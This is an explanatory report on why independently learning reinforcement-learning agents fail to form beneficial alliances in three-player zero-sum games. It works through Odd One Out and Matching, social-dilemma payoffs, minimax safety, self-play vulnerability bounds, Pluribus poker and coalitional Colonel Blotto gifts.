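# Why naive multi-agent reinforcement learning fails to form alliances in competitive many-player games

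## What is an alliance in a competitive game, and what is a naive learner?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, programs called agents learn by trial and error in an environment they share with other learners. Many of the test cases are competitive games. When such a game has three or more players, two of them can often gain by helping each other against a third. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that agents which each learn only from their own reward usually fail to form such alliances, even though the alliances would benefit them.

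The team, all at the AI company DeepMind, found the failure in three-player games small enough to write out in full, and again in Gifting, a longer game in which deep learning agents could exchange gifts. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, a survey of the group's research, that independent learners "fail to discover beneficial alliances in simple models of economic competition". The same agents learned to form alliances once they could sign contracts with one another.

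### Two small games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of actions. A strategy is a player's way of choosing an action. It may involve chance, as when someone playing rock-paper-scissors picks each sign with probability one third. Researchers in reinforcement learning call a strategy a policy and a payoff a reward.

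In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player gains, the others together lose. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) treats this as a special case of the constant-sum game, in which the payoffs add up to a fixed number. The choice of number doesn't affect the players' incentives. For example, subtracting 1/3 from every payoff in a three-player game whose payoffs always sum to 1 makes the game zero-sum and leaves every player with the same reasons for acting. Using "zero-sum" loosely for both kinds of game therefore does no harm.

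Two games of this kind serve as running examples. In each, three players simultaneously choose action 0 or 1 and divide a prize of 1 between them. In Odd One Out, the player whose action differs from the other two takes the whole prize. In Matching, the player whose action differs gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. In both games, if all three choose the same action, each player gets 1/3.

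| Actions of A, B, C | Payoffs in Odd One Out | Payoffs in Matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The labels 0 and 1 are interchangeable, so these four rows cover all eight combinations.

A best response is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible against the other players' given strategies. When every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

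Odd One Out and Matching both have an equilibrium in which every player flips a fair coin. Suppose B and C do so in Odd One Out. Whichever action A picks, B and C both pick the opposite with probability 1/4, and A wins the full prize. All three agree with probability 1/4, and A gets 1/3. Otherwise A gets nothing. A's average is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 for either action, so A cannot raise it. A similar calculation for Matching also gives 1/3.

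The definition of equilibrium doesn't cover two players who change strategy together. Suppose A and B, playing Odd One Out, agree to always choose different actions. C has to match one of them, and the other wins everything. If C keeps flipping a coin, A and B average 1/2 each, up from 1/3, and C gets nothing. In Matching, A and B gain by always choosing the same action instead. A coin-flipping C matches them in half the rounds, so A and B average 5/12 each and C's share drops to 1/6.

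Arrangements like these are alliances, in which two or more players, but not all of them, act so that each does better than if each played only for itself, at the expense of the rest. An alliance needs no communication or formal agreement. A and B would be allies even if they happened to start choosing different actions and kept doing so.

### Why everyone cannot gain but two players can

Economists and game theorists usually look for room to cooperate by checking whether an outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. If a better outcome of this kind exists, the players might reach it by cooperating.

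Every outcome of a zero-sum game passes the efficiency test when the test is applied to all the players, because the total payoff is fixed and one player can gain only if another loses. Efficiency therefore cannot help anyone choose between outcomes in these games, as Albrecht and colleagues point out. In Odd One Out, for example, the outcome is efficient whether all three players flip coins or two of them ally and leave the third with nothing.

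A and B together receive 1 minus whatever C receives, so they can increase their total at C's expense. If everyone flips coins, A and B together receive 2/3 of the prize on average. Their alliance raises that to the whole prize in Odd One Out and to 5/6 in Matching. Hughes and colleagues therefore apply Pareto efficiency to alliances of k players, where it again distinguishes better outcomes from worse ones. Alliances require at least three players, because the only pair in a two-player zero-sum game includes everyone, and its total is fixed.

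None of this guarantees that A and B will form an alliance. That depends on what each could gain by failing to cooperate with the other, and game theory has a standard way to describe this problem.

### Greed, fear and the social dilemma

Take two players who can each either cooperate or defect, in a game that looks the same from both sides. Four payoffs describe it. R is the reward each gets if both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) took over from earlier social science a set of inequalities between these payoffs, and Hughes and colleagues use them as follows. The game is a social dilemma if

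- R > P, so that both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
- R > S, so that nobody wants to be the only one cooperating when both could;
- T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition gives players a reason to defect. If T exceeds R, a player gains by exploiting a co-player who cooperates, which is usually called greed. If P exceeds S, a player who expects defection does better by defecting too, which is called fear. Both terms refer to differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* explicitly rules out any claim about what the players feel, and the same caution applies to learning programs.

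Three classic games show the possible combinations. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) sorts them in the usual way: greed alone gives Chicken, fear alone gives Stag Hunt, and the two together give the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs that Albrecht and colleagues use, they look like this:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 6 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
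| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −5 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 2 |

In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter gains nothing by abandoning a partner who is sure to turn up, but the partner may not turn up. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

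A social dilemma is strict if it also satisfies 2R > T + S, which means that two players earn more in total when both cooperate than when one exploits the other. All three games in the table satisfy this inequality. But if T in Chicken rises from 7 to 12, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 7 each per round, while two who always cooperate get 6. Some definitions of a social dilemma, such as the one in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), require the inequality and so exclude such cases. The looser definition is more useful for alliances, because two allies in Odd One Out profit by doing different things.

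Hughes and colleagues call it an alliance dilemma when a social dilemma of this kind arises between two players inside a larger zero-sum game.

### What makes a learner naive

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to earn more. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy in small steps. The policy depends on a list of numbers θ, usually the weights of a neural network, which determine how probable each action is. Each step shifts θ in the direction that raises expected reward. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), the method Hughes and colleagues used, also trains an estimator to predict how much reward to expect, and makes an action more likely when it earns more reward than predicted.

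Nothing in that description mentions other players. The simplest way to train several agents is therefore to give each one a single-agent algorithm and let it work from its own observations, actions and rewards. Textbooks call this independent learning, and the agents naive learners. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, wrote down the rule for two players. If V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is the total reward that player 1 can expect when the players' policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂, then player 1 repeatedly makes the update

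θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

where δ is the size of the step. The derivative is with respect to θ₁ only, so the calculation treats θ₂ as a constant. But θ₂ is not constant. Player 2 is making the mirror-image update at the same time, and the direction in which θ₂ moves depends on how player 1 has been behaving. The rule has no term for that dependence. A naive learner can pick up that some action pays well against what its co-players are doing now. Helping a co-player today so that it learns to help back tomorrow has a value that the update leaves out.

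Later work has kept the definition. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) gives the same update and describes naive learners as assuming that other agents stay static between episodes. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the naive learners are language models. They receive a description of the game and the latest pair of moves, and update their parameters after each episode as if the opponent were a fixed part of the environment. "Naive" thus describes what the learning rule takes into account, so even a very large and capable model can be a naive learner.

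Papers use different terms for the other players. Foerster and colleagues say "opponents" for convenience, even where the game is not zero-sum. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses "co-players", which suits alliances better because a player in Matching can be a rival in one round and a partner in the next.

When a learner treats its co-players as part of the environment, the environment seems to keep changing even though the rules of the game stay the same. In Matching, the average payoff of action 0 rises if B starts to play 0 more often and falls again if B returns to its earlier behaviour. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Many single-agent methods assume a stationary environment, so independent learners may cycle through strategies or never settle.

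Naive learners can cooperate. Albrecht and colleagues trained two of them on a grid with two items to collect, one of which the agents had to collect together for a reward to both. The independent learners found the best joint plan. They also learned faster than a single central learner, which had to explore 36 pairs of actions while each independent learner explored 6 actions. Cooperation was easy there because collecting the shared item rewarded each agent directly and neither could gain by refusing to help the other.

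Naive learners do worse in social dilemmas. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of them on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where players can in principle sustain cooperation because they can respond to each other's last move. Starting from random policies, the learners ended up defecting with high probability. This tendency is strong but not universal. Albrecht and colleagues cite an idealised analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes in which Q-learning, another independent method, can behave chaotically in the Prisoner's Dilemma and average more than the equilibrium payoff. Both players can gain together in these two-player games, but in a three-player zero-sum game, any gain for a pair is a loss for the third player, who is also learning.

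Agents are usually trained by self-play. Broadly, the term means only that all the agents run the same learning algorithm. In the narrower and more common sense, an agent trains against copies of itself and learns to remove the weaknesses it finds in its own play. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, reached champion level this way. Backgammon is a two-player zero-sum game, and Gemp and colleagues describe the Nash equilibrium as a widely accepted solution for such games. With more than two players, they write, "it is less clear what optimal play entails".

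## Why does an unexploitable strategy stop protecting a player when there are three?

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can work out a strategy in advance, ignore everything the opponent does, and still never average less than a known payoff. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let A be the table of player 1's payoffs, and let x and y be the two players' strategies, including those that involve chance. Hughes and colleagues state the theorem as

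max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = V

On the left, player 1 commits to a strategy first and player 2 answers with whatever hurts player 1 most. On the right, player 2 commits first. The two sides are equal by the theorem, so a player loses nothing by going first, even though this reveals the strategy to the opponent. Player 1 can therefore secure an average of V, the value of the game, and player 2 can prevent player 1 from getting more. In rock-paper-scissors, V is 0, and a player secures it by choosing rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each.

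Every Nash equilibrium strategy in such a game gives this protection. At an equilibrium, player 2 cannot raise its own payoff by changing strategy. It also cannot lower player 1's payoff, because the two payoffs have a fixed total and lowering one would raise the other.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, point out that two players who compute equilibrium strategies separately are still at an equilibrium when they play each other. An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it can win less than a strategy that targets a particular opponent's mistakes. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy breaks even, while always playing paper would win every round. But in a complicated game, opponents make mistakes that lose even to equilibrium play, so programs that approximate an equilibrium have beaten strong humans without studying them.

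### Three players in Odd One Out

The argument for safety no longer holds when there is a third player. Equilibrium still means that neither B nor C can gain by changing strategy alone. But B may be able to change strategy in a way that lowers A's payoff and raises C's. B and C may also both gain if they change together.

In Odd One Out, A can lose its entire equilibrium payoff of 1/3. If A flips a coin, it averages 2/3 when B and C choose the same action and 0 when they choose different ones, so it averages 1/3 only if B and C match half the time. They still match half the time if only one of them stops flipping a coin. But if B settles on 0 and C on 1, A gets 0.

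No other strategy would help A, because both actions lose. A can therefore guarantee only 0, which any strategy achieves because payoffs in this game are never negative. The same is true for B and C. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' guarantees add up to the whole total, but in Odd One Out they add up to 0 out of a prize of 1.

B and C can leave A with nothing without plotting against it, because their opposite actions are part of another Nash equilibrium whatever A does. If B switched from 0 to 1, it would match C and get at most a third of the prize, and only when staying at 0 would have won B all of it. A therefore gets 1/3 in one equilibrium and 0 in another, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game a player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium.

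Multiple equilibria cause trouble even when no players team up against another. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players simultaneously pick points on a ring and want to be far from one another. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player independently computes an equilibrium and picks its own point from it, the players will probably end up unevenly spaced.

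A fixed total also doesn't simplify a three-player game as it does a two-player one. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who has no choices and pays or collects the difference. The original two players still face the same problem. Brown and Sandholm use this construction to show that finding an equilibrium in three-player zero-sum games is at least as hard as in two-player games that are not zero-sum, and nobody knows an efficient method for those. The same construction can make a Prisoner's Dilemma part of a zero-sum game.

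### Does knowing the co-players help?

In Odd One Out, A would get 0 even if it knew in advance what B and C would do. In Matching, A can guarantee an average of at least 1/6 by flipping a coin, which averages 1/6 if B and C play the same action and 1/2 if they don't. Any other fixed strategy guarantees less, because B and C can both play the action that A plays less often. But if A could see that B and C were both playing action 0, it could play 0 too and get 1/3.

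In *Securing Equal Share*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved general results about when a learner can be sure of an equal share, meaning 1/n of the total, in an n-player game that treats all players alike. The opponents must all use the same strategy, and they must not change it too quickly for the learner to model them. If either condition fails, there are games in which no learner can secure an equal share.

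Odd One Out shows why the opponents' strategies need to be the same. In Matching, no single strategy is safe even against two identical opponents, so the learner has to model them. Ge and colleagues use Matching as their example, under the name majority vote, with every payoff multiplied by 3 and then reduced by 1.

### Measuring the loss

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, measure how much a player stands to lose when its co-players change. They call the quantity vulnerability. For player i, with sᵢ for its own strategy and s for the strategies of all the players together, it is

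Vulᵢ(s, S′) = uᵢ(s) − min uᵢ(sᵢ, s′)

Here uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, and the minimum runs over the combinations s′ of co-player strategies in the set S′. The co-players choose independently, with no shared signal. S′ may contain every combination available to them, or only those they might plausibly have learned. If it contains every combination, flipping a coin has a vulnerability of 1/3 in Odd One Out and 1/6 in Matching. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has a vulnerability of 0.

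MacQueen and Wright illustrate the idea with a small game, Offense-Defense. Player 0 can relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. An attack on player 0 takes β from it if it is relaxing and nothing if it is defending. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 is busy attacking player 0, player 1 takes β from player 2, and the same holds with the roles swapped. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out. When player 0 relaxes, the payoffs are:

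| Players 1 and 2 | Player 0 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 attacks 0, 2 attacks 1 | −β | 0 | β |
| Both attack 0 | −2β | β | β |

The first row is a Nash equilibrium. Player 0 would gain nothing by defending, because nobody is attacking it. Player 1 would gain nothing by switching to attack player 0, because it would lose as much to player 2 as it took from player 0. But player 0 would lose β from that switch, as the second row shows. If players 1 and 2 both switch to attacking player 0, it loses 2β and each of them gains β. The vulnerability of relaxing is therefore 2β.

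Unlike the players in Odd One Out, player 0 has a safe choice. Defending always earns 0, and it is also an equilibrium strategy against two players who attack each other. But defending and relaxing earn the same against those co-players, so a learner that trained only with them would have no reason to prefer defending. A learner that was occasionally attacked during training would probably learn to defend.

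### What self-play converges to

Many self-play algorithms work by reducing regret. A player's regret after T rounds is the difference between what the best single action would have earned if played in every round and what the player actually earned. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies of two no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium, whose strategies have the minimax guarantee.

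The standard theorem gives a weaker guarantee when there are more than two players. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* (2022) explains that the average joint play of no-regret learners approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that no player would do better on average by committing to one action in advance while the others keep following the distribution.

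The players' actions in such a distribution can depend on each other, as drivers' actions do at a traffic light. *Tree Search for Simultaneous Move Games via Equilibrium Approximation* (2024) explains that separate learners can produce this dependence without a signal because they keep responding to one another, which leaves a correlation in their average play.

An alliance can be a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by committing to one action in advance. Suppose that in Odd One Out a shared coin toss decides which of A and B plays 0 and which plays 1, while C flips its own coin. A and B average 1/2 each, and C gets 0 whatever it does. If A committed to always playing 0, B would match it half the time, and A's average would fall to 1/3. By symmetry, neither A nor B gains by committing to either action.

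To use A's half of this arrangement with new co-players, a programmer would have to extract it, usually by keeping only how often A takes each action. MacQueen and Wright call this the marginal strategy, and here it is a fair coin flip. If all three players use their marginal strategies, they get 1/3 each and the alliance is gone, because it consisted of the correlation between A's actions and B's.

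The extracted strategies may not even form an equilibrium. In another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, two players get payoffs of 1 and 0 if both choose a, 0 and 1 if both choose b, and −1 each if they choose differently. Playing (a, a) half the time and (b, b) the other half is a coarse correlated equilibrium worth 1/2 to each. If they play their marginal strategies instead, each independently chooses a or b with equal probability and averages −1/4. The first player could then raise its average to 0 by always choosing a.

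These results apply to no-regret algorithms, and a naive learner does not necessarily use one. Hughes and colleagues note that in practice reinforcement learning reliably finds the Nash equilibrium in social dilemmas, though no theorem guarantees it.

Ge and colleagues tested self-play against opponents it hadn't trained with. In the majority vote game, two fixed opponents played action 0 with probability 0.49 and action 1 with probability 0.51, so the learner did slightly better by always playing 1. Self-play settled on always playing 0 in 42% to 52% of 100 runs, depending on the version. Some versions started from the opponents' strategy, and some were also penalised for straying from it. Hedge, a no-regret algorithm that learned directly against these opponents, chose 1 every time.

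The stakes in that game were tiny, about 0.01 per round either way. In a second game, which the team designed for 30 players, every version of self-play reached the equilibrium and averaged −12.67 against the chosen opponents, while Hedge earned 1.00. The team picked both games as worst cases to make self-play fail. They show that it can fail even when the opponents are identical and never adapt. Agents that learned the board game Diplomacy by self-play have also done badly with unfamiliar co-players.

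### When the guarantees survive

MacQueen and Wright looked for many-player games in which self-play is safe. They start from polymatrix games, in which each player plays a two-player game against every other player, uses the same strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. If the two players' payoffs in each of these games add up to a constant, the marginal strategies from any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium when played independently.

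That alone doesn't make a strategy safe, since Offense-Defense is a game of this kind. Relaxing is part of an equilibrium of the whole game there, but not of the separate games player 0 plays with each attacker. Player 1 holds back from attacking player 0 only because player 2 would punish it. MacQueen and Wright therefore add a second condition, subgame stability. A game is subgame stable with error γ if, at every equilibrium of the whole game, no player could gain more than γ in any one of its two-player games by changing its strategy there.

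Under both conditions, a player with k partners has a vulnerability of at most kγ. The co-players can hurt it only pair by pair, so they gain nothing by coordinating their attack. Each pair plays a two-player constant-sum game, where one side can lose no more than the other could gain, which is at most γ. In Offense-Defense, k is 2 and γ is β, so the bound is 2β, which is exactly what player 0 can lose.

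Most games cannot be written exactly as a sum of two-player games between pairs of players, but some nearly can. If every payoff in an n-player game is within δ of the corresponding payoff in a suitable polymatrix game, the vulnerability of a strategy learned through self-play is at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ.

Odd One Out is far from any such game, because A's payoff depends on whether B and C agree. If A's payoff from playing 0 were the sum of a part that depends on B and a part that depends on C, its total over the two cases where B and C agree would equal its total over the two cases where they differ. The actual totals are 4/3 and 0. Even if that gap is spread evenly over the four cases, an error of 1/3 remains in each. So δ is at least 1/3 and the bound is at least 2/3, which is too large to help a player who expects 1/3.

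A game may also be unsafe as a whole but safe in the part that competent players reach. In Bad Card, another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, a dealer gives one of three players a bad card. If that player stays in, they win only if both others fold good cards. That outcome depends on all three players, so the game is not a sum of pairwise games. But folding a good card is strictly dominated, meaning that another action always gives a better result. If nobody folds a good card, the rest of the game is an exact sum of pairwise games.

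Not all no-regret learners give up strictly dominated actions, although MacQueen and Wright assume they do. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) constructed no-regret algorithms that converge to coarse correlated equilibria made up entirely of strictly dominated strategies. The poker results don't depend on that assumption, because a separate proof covers counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the method behind most strong poker programs. At each decision in a game, CFR calculates how much better the alternatives would have done and shifts towards those that would have done better.

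### The poker exception

Pluribus learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker by playing against copies of itself with a form of CFR, and searched for better moves during play. Its strategy was not guaranteed to be an equilibrium or to be safe. Over 10,000 hands with five professionals and one copy of Pluribus at the table, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25. At tables with one professional and five copies of Pluribus, it won 32 thousandths, with a standard error of 15. Brown and Sandholm consider the first figure a very high win rate against such players.

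MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good poker players stay in a part of the game that is close to a subgame-stable sum of pairs. Texas hold'em is too large to check, so they tested this on three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards, one private card per player, one public card and two rounds of betting. They trained 900 sets of strategies by self-play with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, and divided them into 30 groups. For each group, they searched for the polymatrix game that best fitted the payoffs.

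The fit was close, with δ averaging 0.009 and γ averaging 0.004, which limits the vulnerability to about 0.026. The bounds averaged 2.5 times the worst loss the team found when it played the strategies in a group against each other, so the actual losses were around 0.01. CFR+ also came within 0.013 of a Nash equilibrium every time, although earlier researchers had believed that CFR could not get reasonably close in this game.

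For comparison, the team built a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to agree on what their signals mean. Players trained in different runs of self-play learned different signals. In this game, δ was 0.5, and a player paired with partners from other runs could lose its whole payoff of 1.

The Leduc experiment supports the conjecture, but its co-players were similar. They all came from the same algorithm, with starting values that differed by at most 0.001. On a scale from 0 (identical play) to 1 (completely different play), the two most dissimilar sets of strategies in a group differed by only 0.21 to 0.26. The group with the most varied strategies also had the highest vulnerability. The experiment did not include two players who had learned to work together against the third.

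Ge and colleagues offer another reason why a good strategy may do well in poker, at least online. On a platform with N users and random seating, playing against n − 1 of them is almost the same as playing against n − 1 copies of the average user. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the difference is at most 2(n − 2)²/N, or 0.0032 for six-player tables and 10,000 users. The average user also changes slowly, so both of their conditions roughly hold. This reasoning does little to explain the results against five professionals, who came from a pool of only 13.

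Those matches gave the professionals little reason to help each other. Each played under an alias, and they divided $50,000 according to individual performance, so a larger share for one meant less for the rest. The copies of Pluribus played a fixed strategy and could not tell who their opponents were, so they could not deliberately collude. Facebook AI (2019), where Brown worked on Pluribus, acknowledged that poker gives players limited opportunity to communicate and collude, and that the approach may not succeed in every multi-agent setting.

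## Why is forming an alliance a social dilemma, and how often does it arise?

Poker gives players little chance to help each other, but in Matching and Odd One Out any two players can gain at the third's expense. Whether they also have a reason to betray each other depends on what the third player does. Hughes and colleagues therefore fix the third player's strategy, calling that player "stubborn", and look at the two-player game that remains. Its payoffs no longer add up to a constant. If this game is a social dilemma, the pair faces an alliance dilemma. The same definition applies to games with more players when everyone outside the pair is stubborn.

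### The two reduced games

Suppose C stubbornly plays 0. The payoffs to A and B are then:

| Actions of A, B | Matching | Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |

In Matching, A and B do best together if both play 1, which makes C the odd player and leaves C with nothing. Cooperating therefore means differing from C. In Odd One Out, both playing 1 hands C the whole prize, while both playing 0 gives everyone a third. Cooperating there means matching C. Reading the four payoffs off the table gives:

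| Game | Cooperating means | R | T | S | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | differing from C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Odd One Out | matching C | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

Matching and Odd One Out are both social dilemmas, for opposite reasons. In Matching, a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner, but a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of the 1/3 it would have got by defecting. In Odd One Out, cooperating carries no risk, because a player whose partner defects gets 0 either way, but defecting against a cooperative partner triples the payoff.

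Each game lies on the border between two of the classic dilemmas. Matching has T = R, which puts it exactly between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt in the orderings given in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*. This makes it harsher than Stag Hunt. If B cooperates with probability r, A averages r/2 by cooperating and r/2 + (1 − r)/3 by defecting, so defecting is better unless r is 1, when the two are equal. In Odd One Out, A averages r/3 by cooperating and r by defecting, so defection becomes more attractive as B becomes more reliable.

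The Matching dilemma is strict because two cooperators earn 1 in total, while a defector and a cooperator earn only 1/2. The dilemma in Odd One Out isn't strict, since two cooperators earn 2/3 between them and a defector and a cooperator together earn the whole prize. A and B would do better by taking turns to play 1, which would give each an average of 1/2 and leave C with nothing. But each would have to accept 0 in some rounds and trust the other to do the same later.

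### When the third player mixes its actions

When C flips a fair coin, as in the examples at the start of this report, an alliance between A and B involves no dilemma. If either breaks it, both drop from 5/12 to 1/4 in Matching and from 1/2 to 1/6 in Odd One Out. Their only problem is finding a matching pair of actions in Matching, or a differing pair in Odd One Out.

The dilemma returns when C leans towards one action. In Matching, any lean is enough. If C plays 0 in 60% of rounds, A and B average 0.43 each when both play 1 and 0.40 each when both play 0, but a player who plays 1 while its partner plays 0 averages only 0.20. In Odd One Out, the dilemma returns only if C plays its rarer action in fewer than a quarter of rounds. Above that level, a player who sticks to C's usual action while its partner does not (the "sucker") wins often enough by accident to earn more than it would if both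 cooperated, so the game is no longer a social dilemma.

### Counting the dilemmas

Matching and Odd One Out belong to the family of games in which three players choose between actions 0 and 1, divide a prize of 1, and face the same rules. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3 by symmetry. Otherwise, one player differs from the other two. That player gets p if it plays 1 against two 0s, or q if it plays 0 against two 1s, and the other two split the rest equally. If no payoff is negative, p and q are both between 0 and 1, and together they describe the whole game.

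Hughes and colleagues drew 1,000 of these games at random and tried 11 stubborn strategies in each. They found a dilemma in 54% of the games and a strict one in 12%. Dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player's strategy was closer to deterministic.

The games are simple enough to check these figures exactly. With C fixed at 0, the payoffs to A and B are:

| | If cooperating means matching C | If cooperating means differing from C |
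|---|---|---|
| R | 1/3 | (1 − q)/2 |
| T | p | (1 − p)/2 |
| S | (1 − p)/2 | p |
| P | (1 − q)/2 | 1/3 |

In the left-hand column, R exceeds P only if q is above 1/3, and exceeds S only if p is above 1/3. When both hold, T also exceeds R, so the game is a dilemma with greed. In the right-hand column, R exceeds P only if q is below 1/3. If p is also below 1/3, P exceeds S, and the game is a dilemma with fear. If p is above 1/3 instead, there is neither greed nor fear. A dilemma therefore exists when p and q are both above 1/3 or both below it.

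Letting C mix its actions adds no further games. Suppose p is above 1/3 and q below it, so that being the only player to choose 1 pays well and being the only player to choose 0 pays badly. Playing 1 then earns A more than playing 0 whatever the others do:

- if both others play 0, A gets p instead of 1/3;
- if both play 1, A gets 1/3 instead of q;
- if they differ, A gets (1 − q)/2, which is above 1/3, instead of (1 − p)/2, which is below it.

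A and B also do better if both play 1 than if both play 0. Playing 1 serves both their individual and joint interests, so neither has a reason to defect. Swapping p and q only swaps the labels of the actions.

Strictness depends on C's payoff, since A and B together receive whatever C does not. When A and B choose different actions, C matches one of them and gets (1 − p)/2 or (1 − q)/2. When they choose the same action, C gets 1/3 by joining them and p or q by being the odd player. If p and q are both above 1/3, C does worse when A and B differ, so no dilemma is strict. If both are below 1/3, C does worse when A and B agree, so every dilemma is strict.

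If p and q are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both exceed 1/3 in 4/9 of games and both fall below it in 1/9. The exact share of games with a dilemma is therefore 5/9 (55.6%), and the share with a strict one is 1/9 (11.1%). Random samples of 1,000 games would typically differ from these values by about 1.6 and 1.0 percentage points, so the reported 54% and 12% fit well. The 12% is a share of all games, since strict dilemmas make up one in five, or 20%, of the games with a dilemma.

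The paper's main text gives the wrong values of p and q for Odd One Out and Matching. According to the paper's own payoff table, Odd One Out is the game with p = q = 1, as in the appendix, and Matching is the game with p = q = 0.

The 5/9 figure is generous because it counts a game if any strategy of C produces a dilemma. Against a C who flips a fair coin, only 2/27 of the games, about 7%, have one. In the 4/9 of games not counted, no alliance is worth forming against a competent opponent, because one action is best for everybody, and once C plays it, A and B cannot together get more than 2/3. So in this family, the games in which two allies could hold a competent C below an equal share are exactly those in which some strategy of C produces a dilemma for the allies. The percentages depend on the uniform draw and on there being only two actions, so we can infer little from them about how common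 the problem is in larger games.

### Alliances that need no trust

Some alliances in constant-sum games avoid the dilemma because helping an ally pays off for the helper directly. Economists and control engineers have studied one such case in detail, using a model called the Colonel Blotto game. Two opponents each divide a budget among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins its value. In the General Lotto version, each side has to keep to its budget only on average, which makes the equilibrium easier to calculate. If the contests are worth φ in total, a player with budget X facing a budget Y wins, on average,

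φ · X/(2Y) if X ≤ Y, and φ · (1 − Y/(2X)) if X > Y.

In the coalitional version, A and B each fight C in a separate set of contests, and C has to split one budget between the two sets. Before C does so, A or B may give part of its own budget to the other. Kovenock and Roberson (2008) proved in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances* that a gift can leave both the giver and the receiver better off, even though the receiver gives nothing in return.

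An example from Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026), in *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, shows how. A has a budget of 0.4 and competes for contests worth 12. B has 1.2 and competes for contests worth 10. C has a budget of 1. If B gives A 0.2, the formulas give these results:

| | No gift | Gift, but C doesn't react | Gift, and C reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's budget against A | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
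| C's budget against B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| A's payoff | 3.16 | 4.74 | 4.24 |
| B's payoff | 9.00 | 8.79 | 9.24 |
| C's payoff | 9.84 | 8.46 | 8.51 |

Without a gift, C divides its budget so that spending a little more on either front would return about 4.17 per unit. B's gift to A raises the return against A to 6.25, because A now holds more that C could win back. It raises the return against B only to 5, because B is now weaker. C therefore moves budget from B to A until the returns are equal again. B loses 0.20 from having less to spend but gains 0.45 from facing a smaller opposing force. A also benefits, because its extra budget outweighs the extra budget C spends against it.

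B doesn't have to trust A or get a promise from it, because B only needs A to spend the gift in its own interest. Kovenock and Roberson call this a self-enforcing alliance without commitment. They suggest that it may help explain American aid to the Soviet Union under the Lend-Lease Act of 1941, which, by some historical accounts, the United States gave without expecting repayment.

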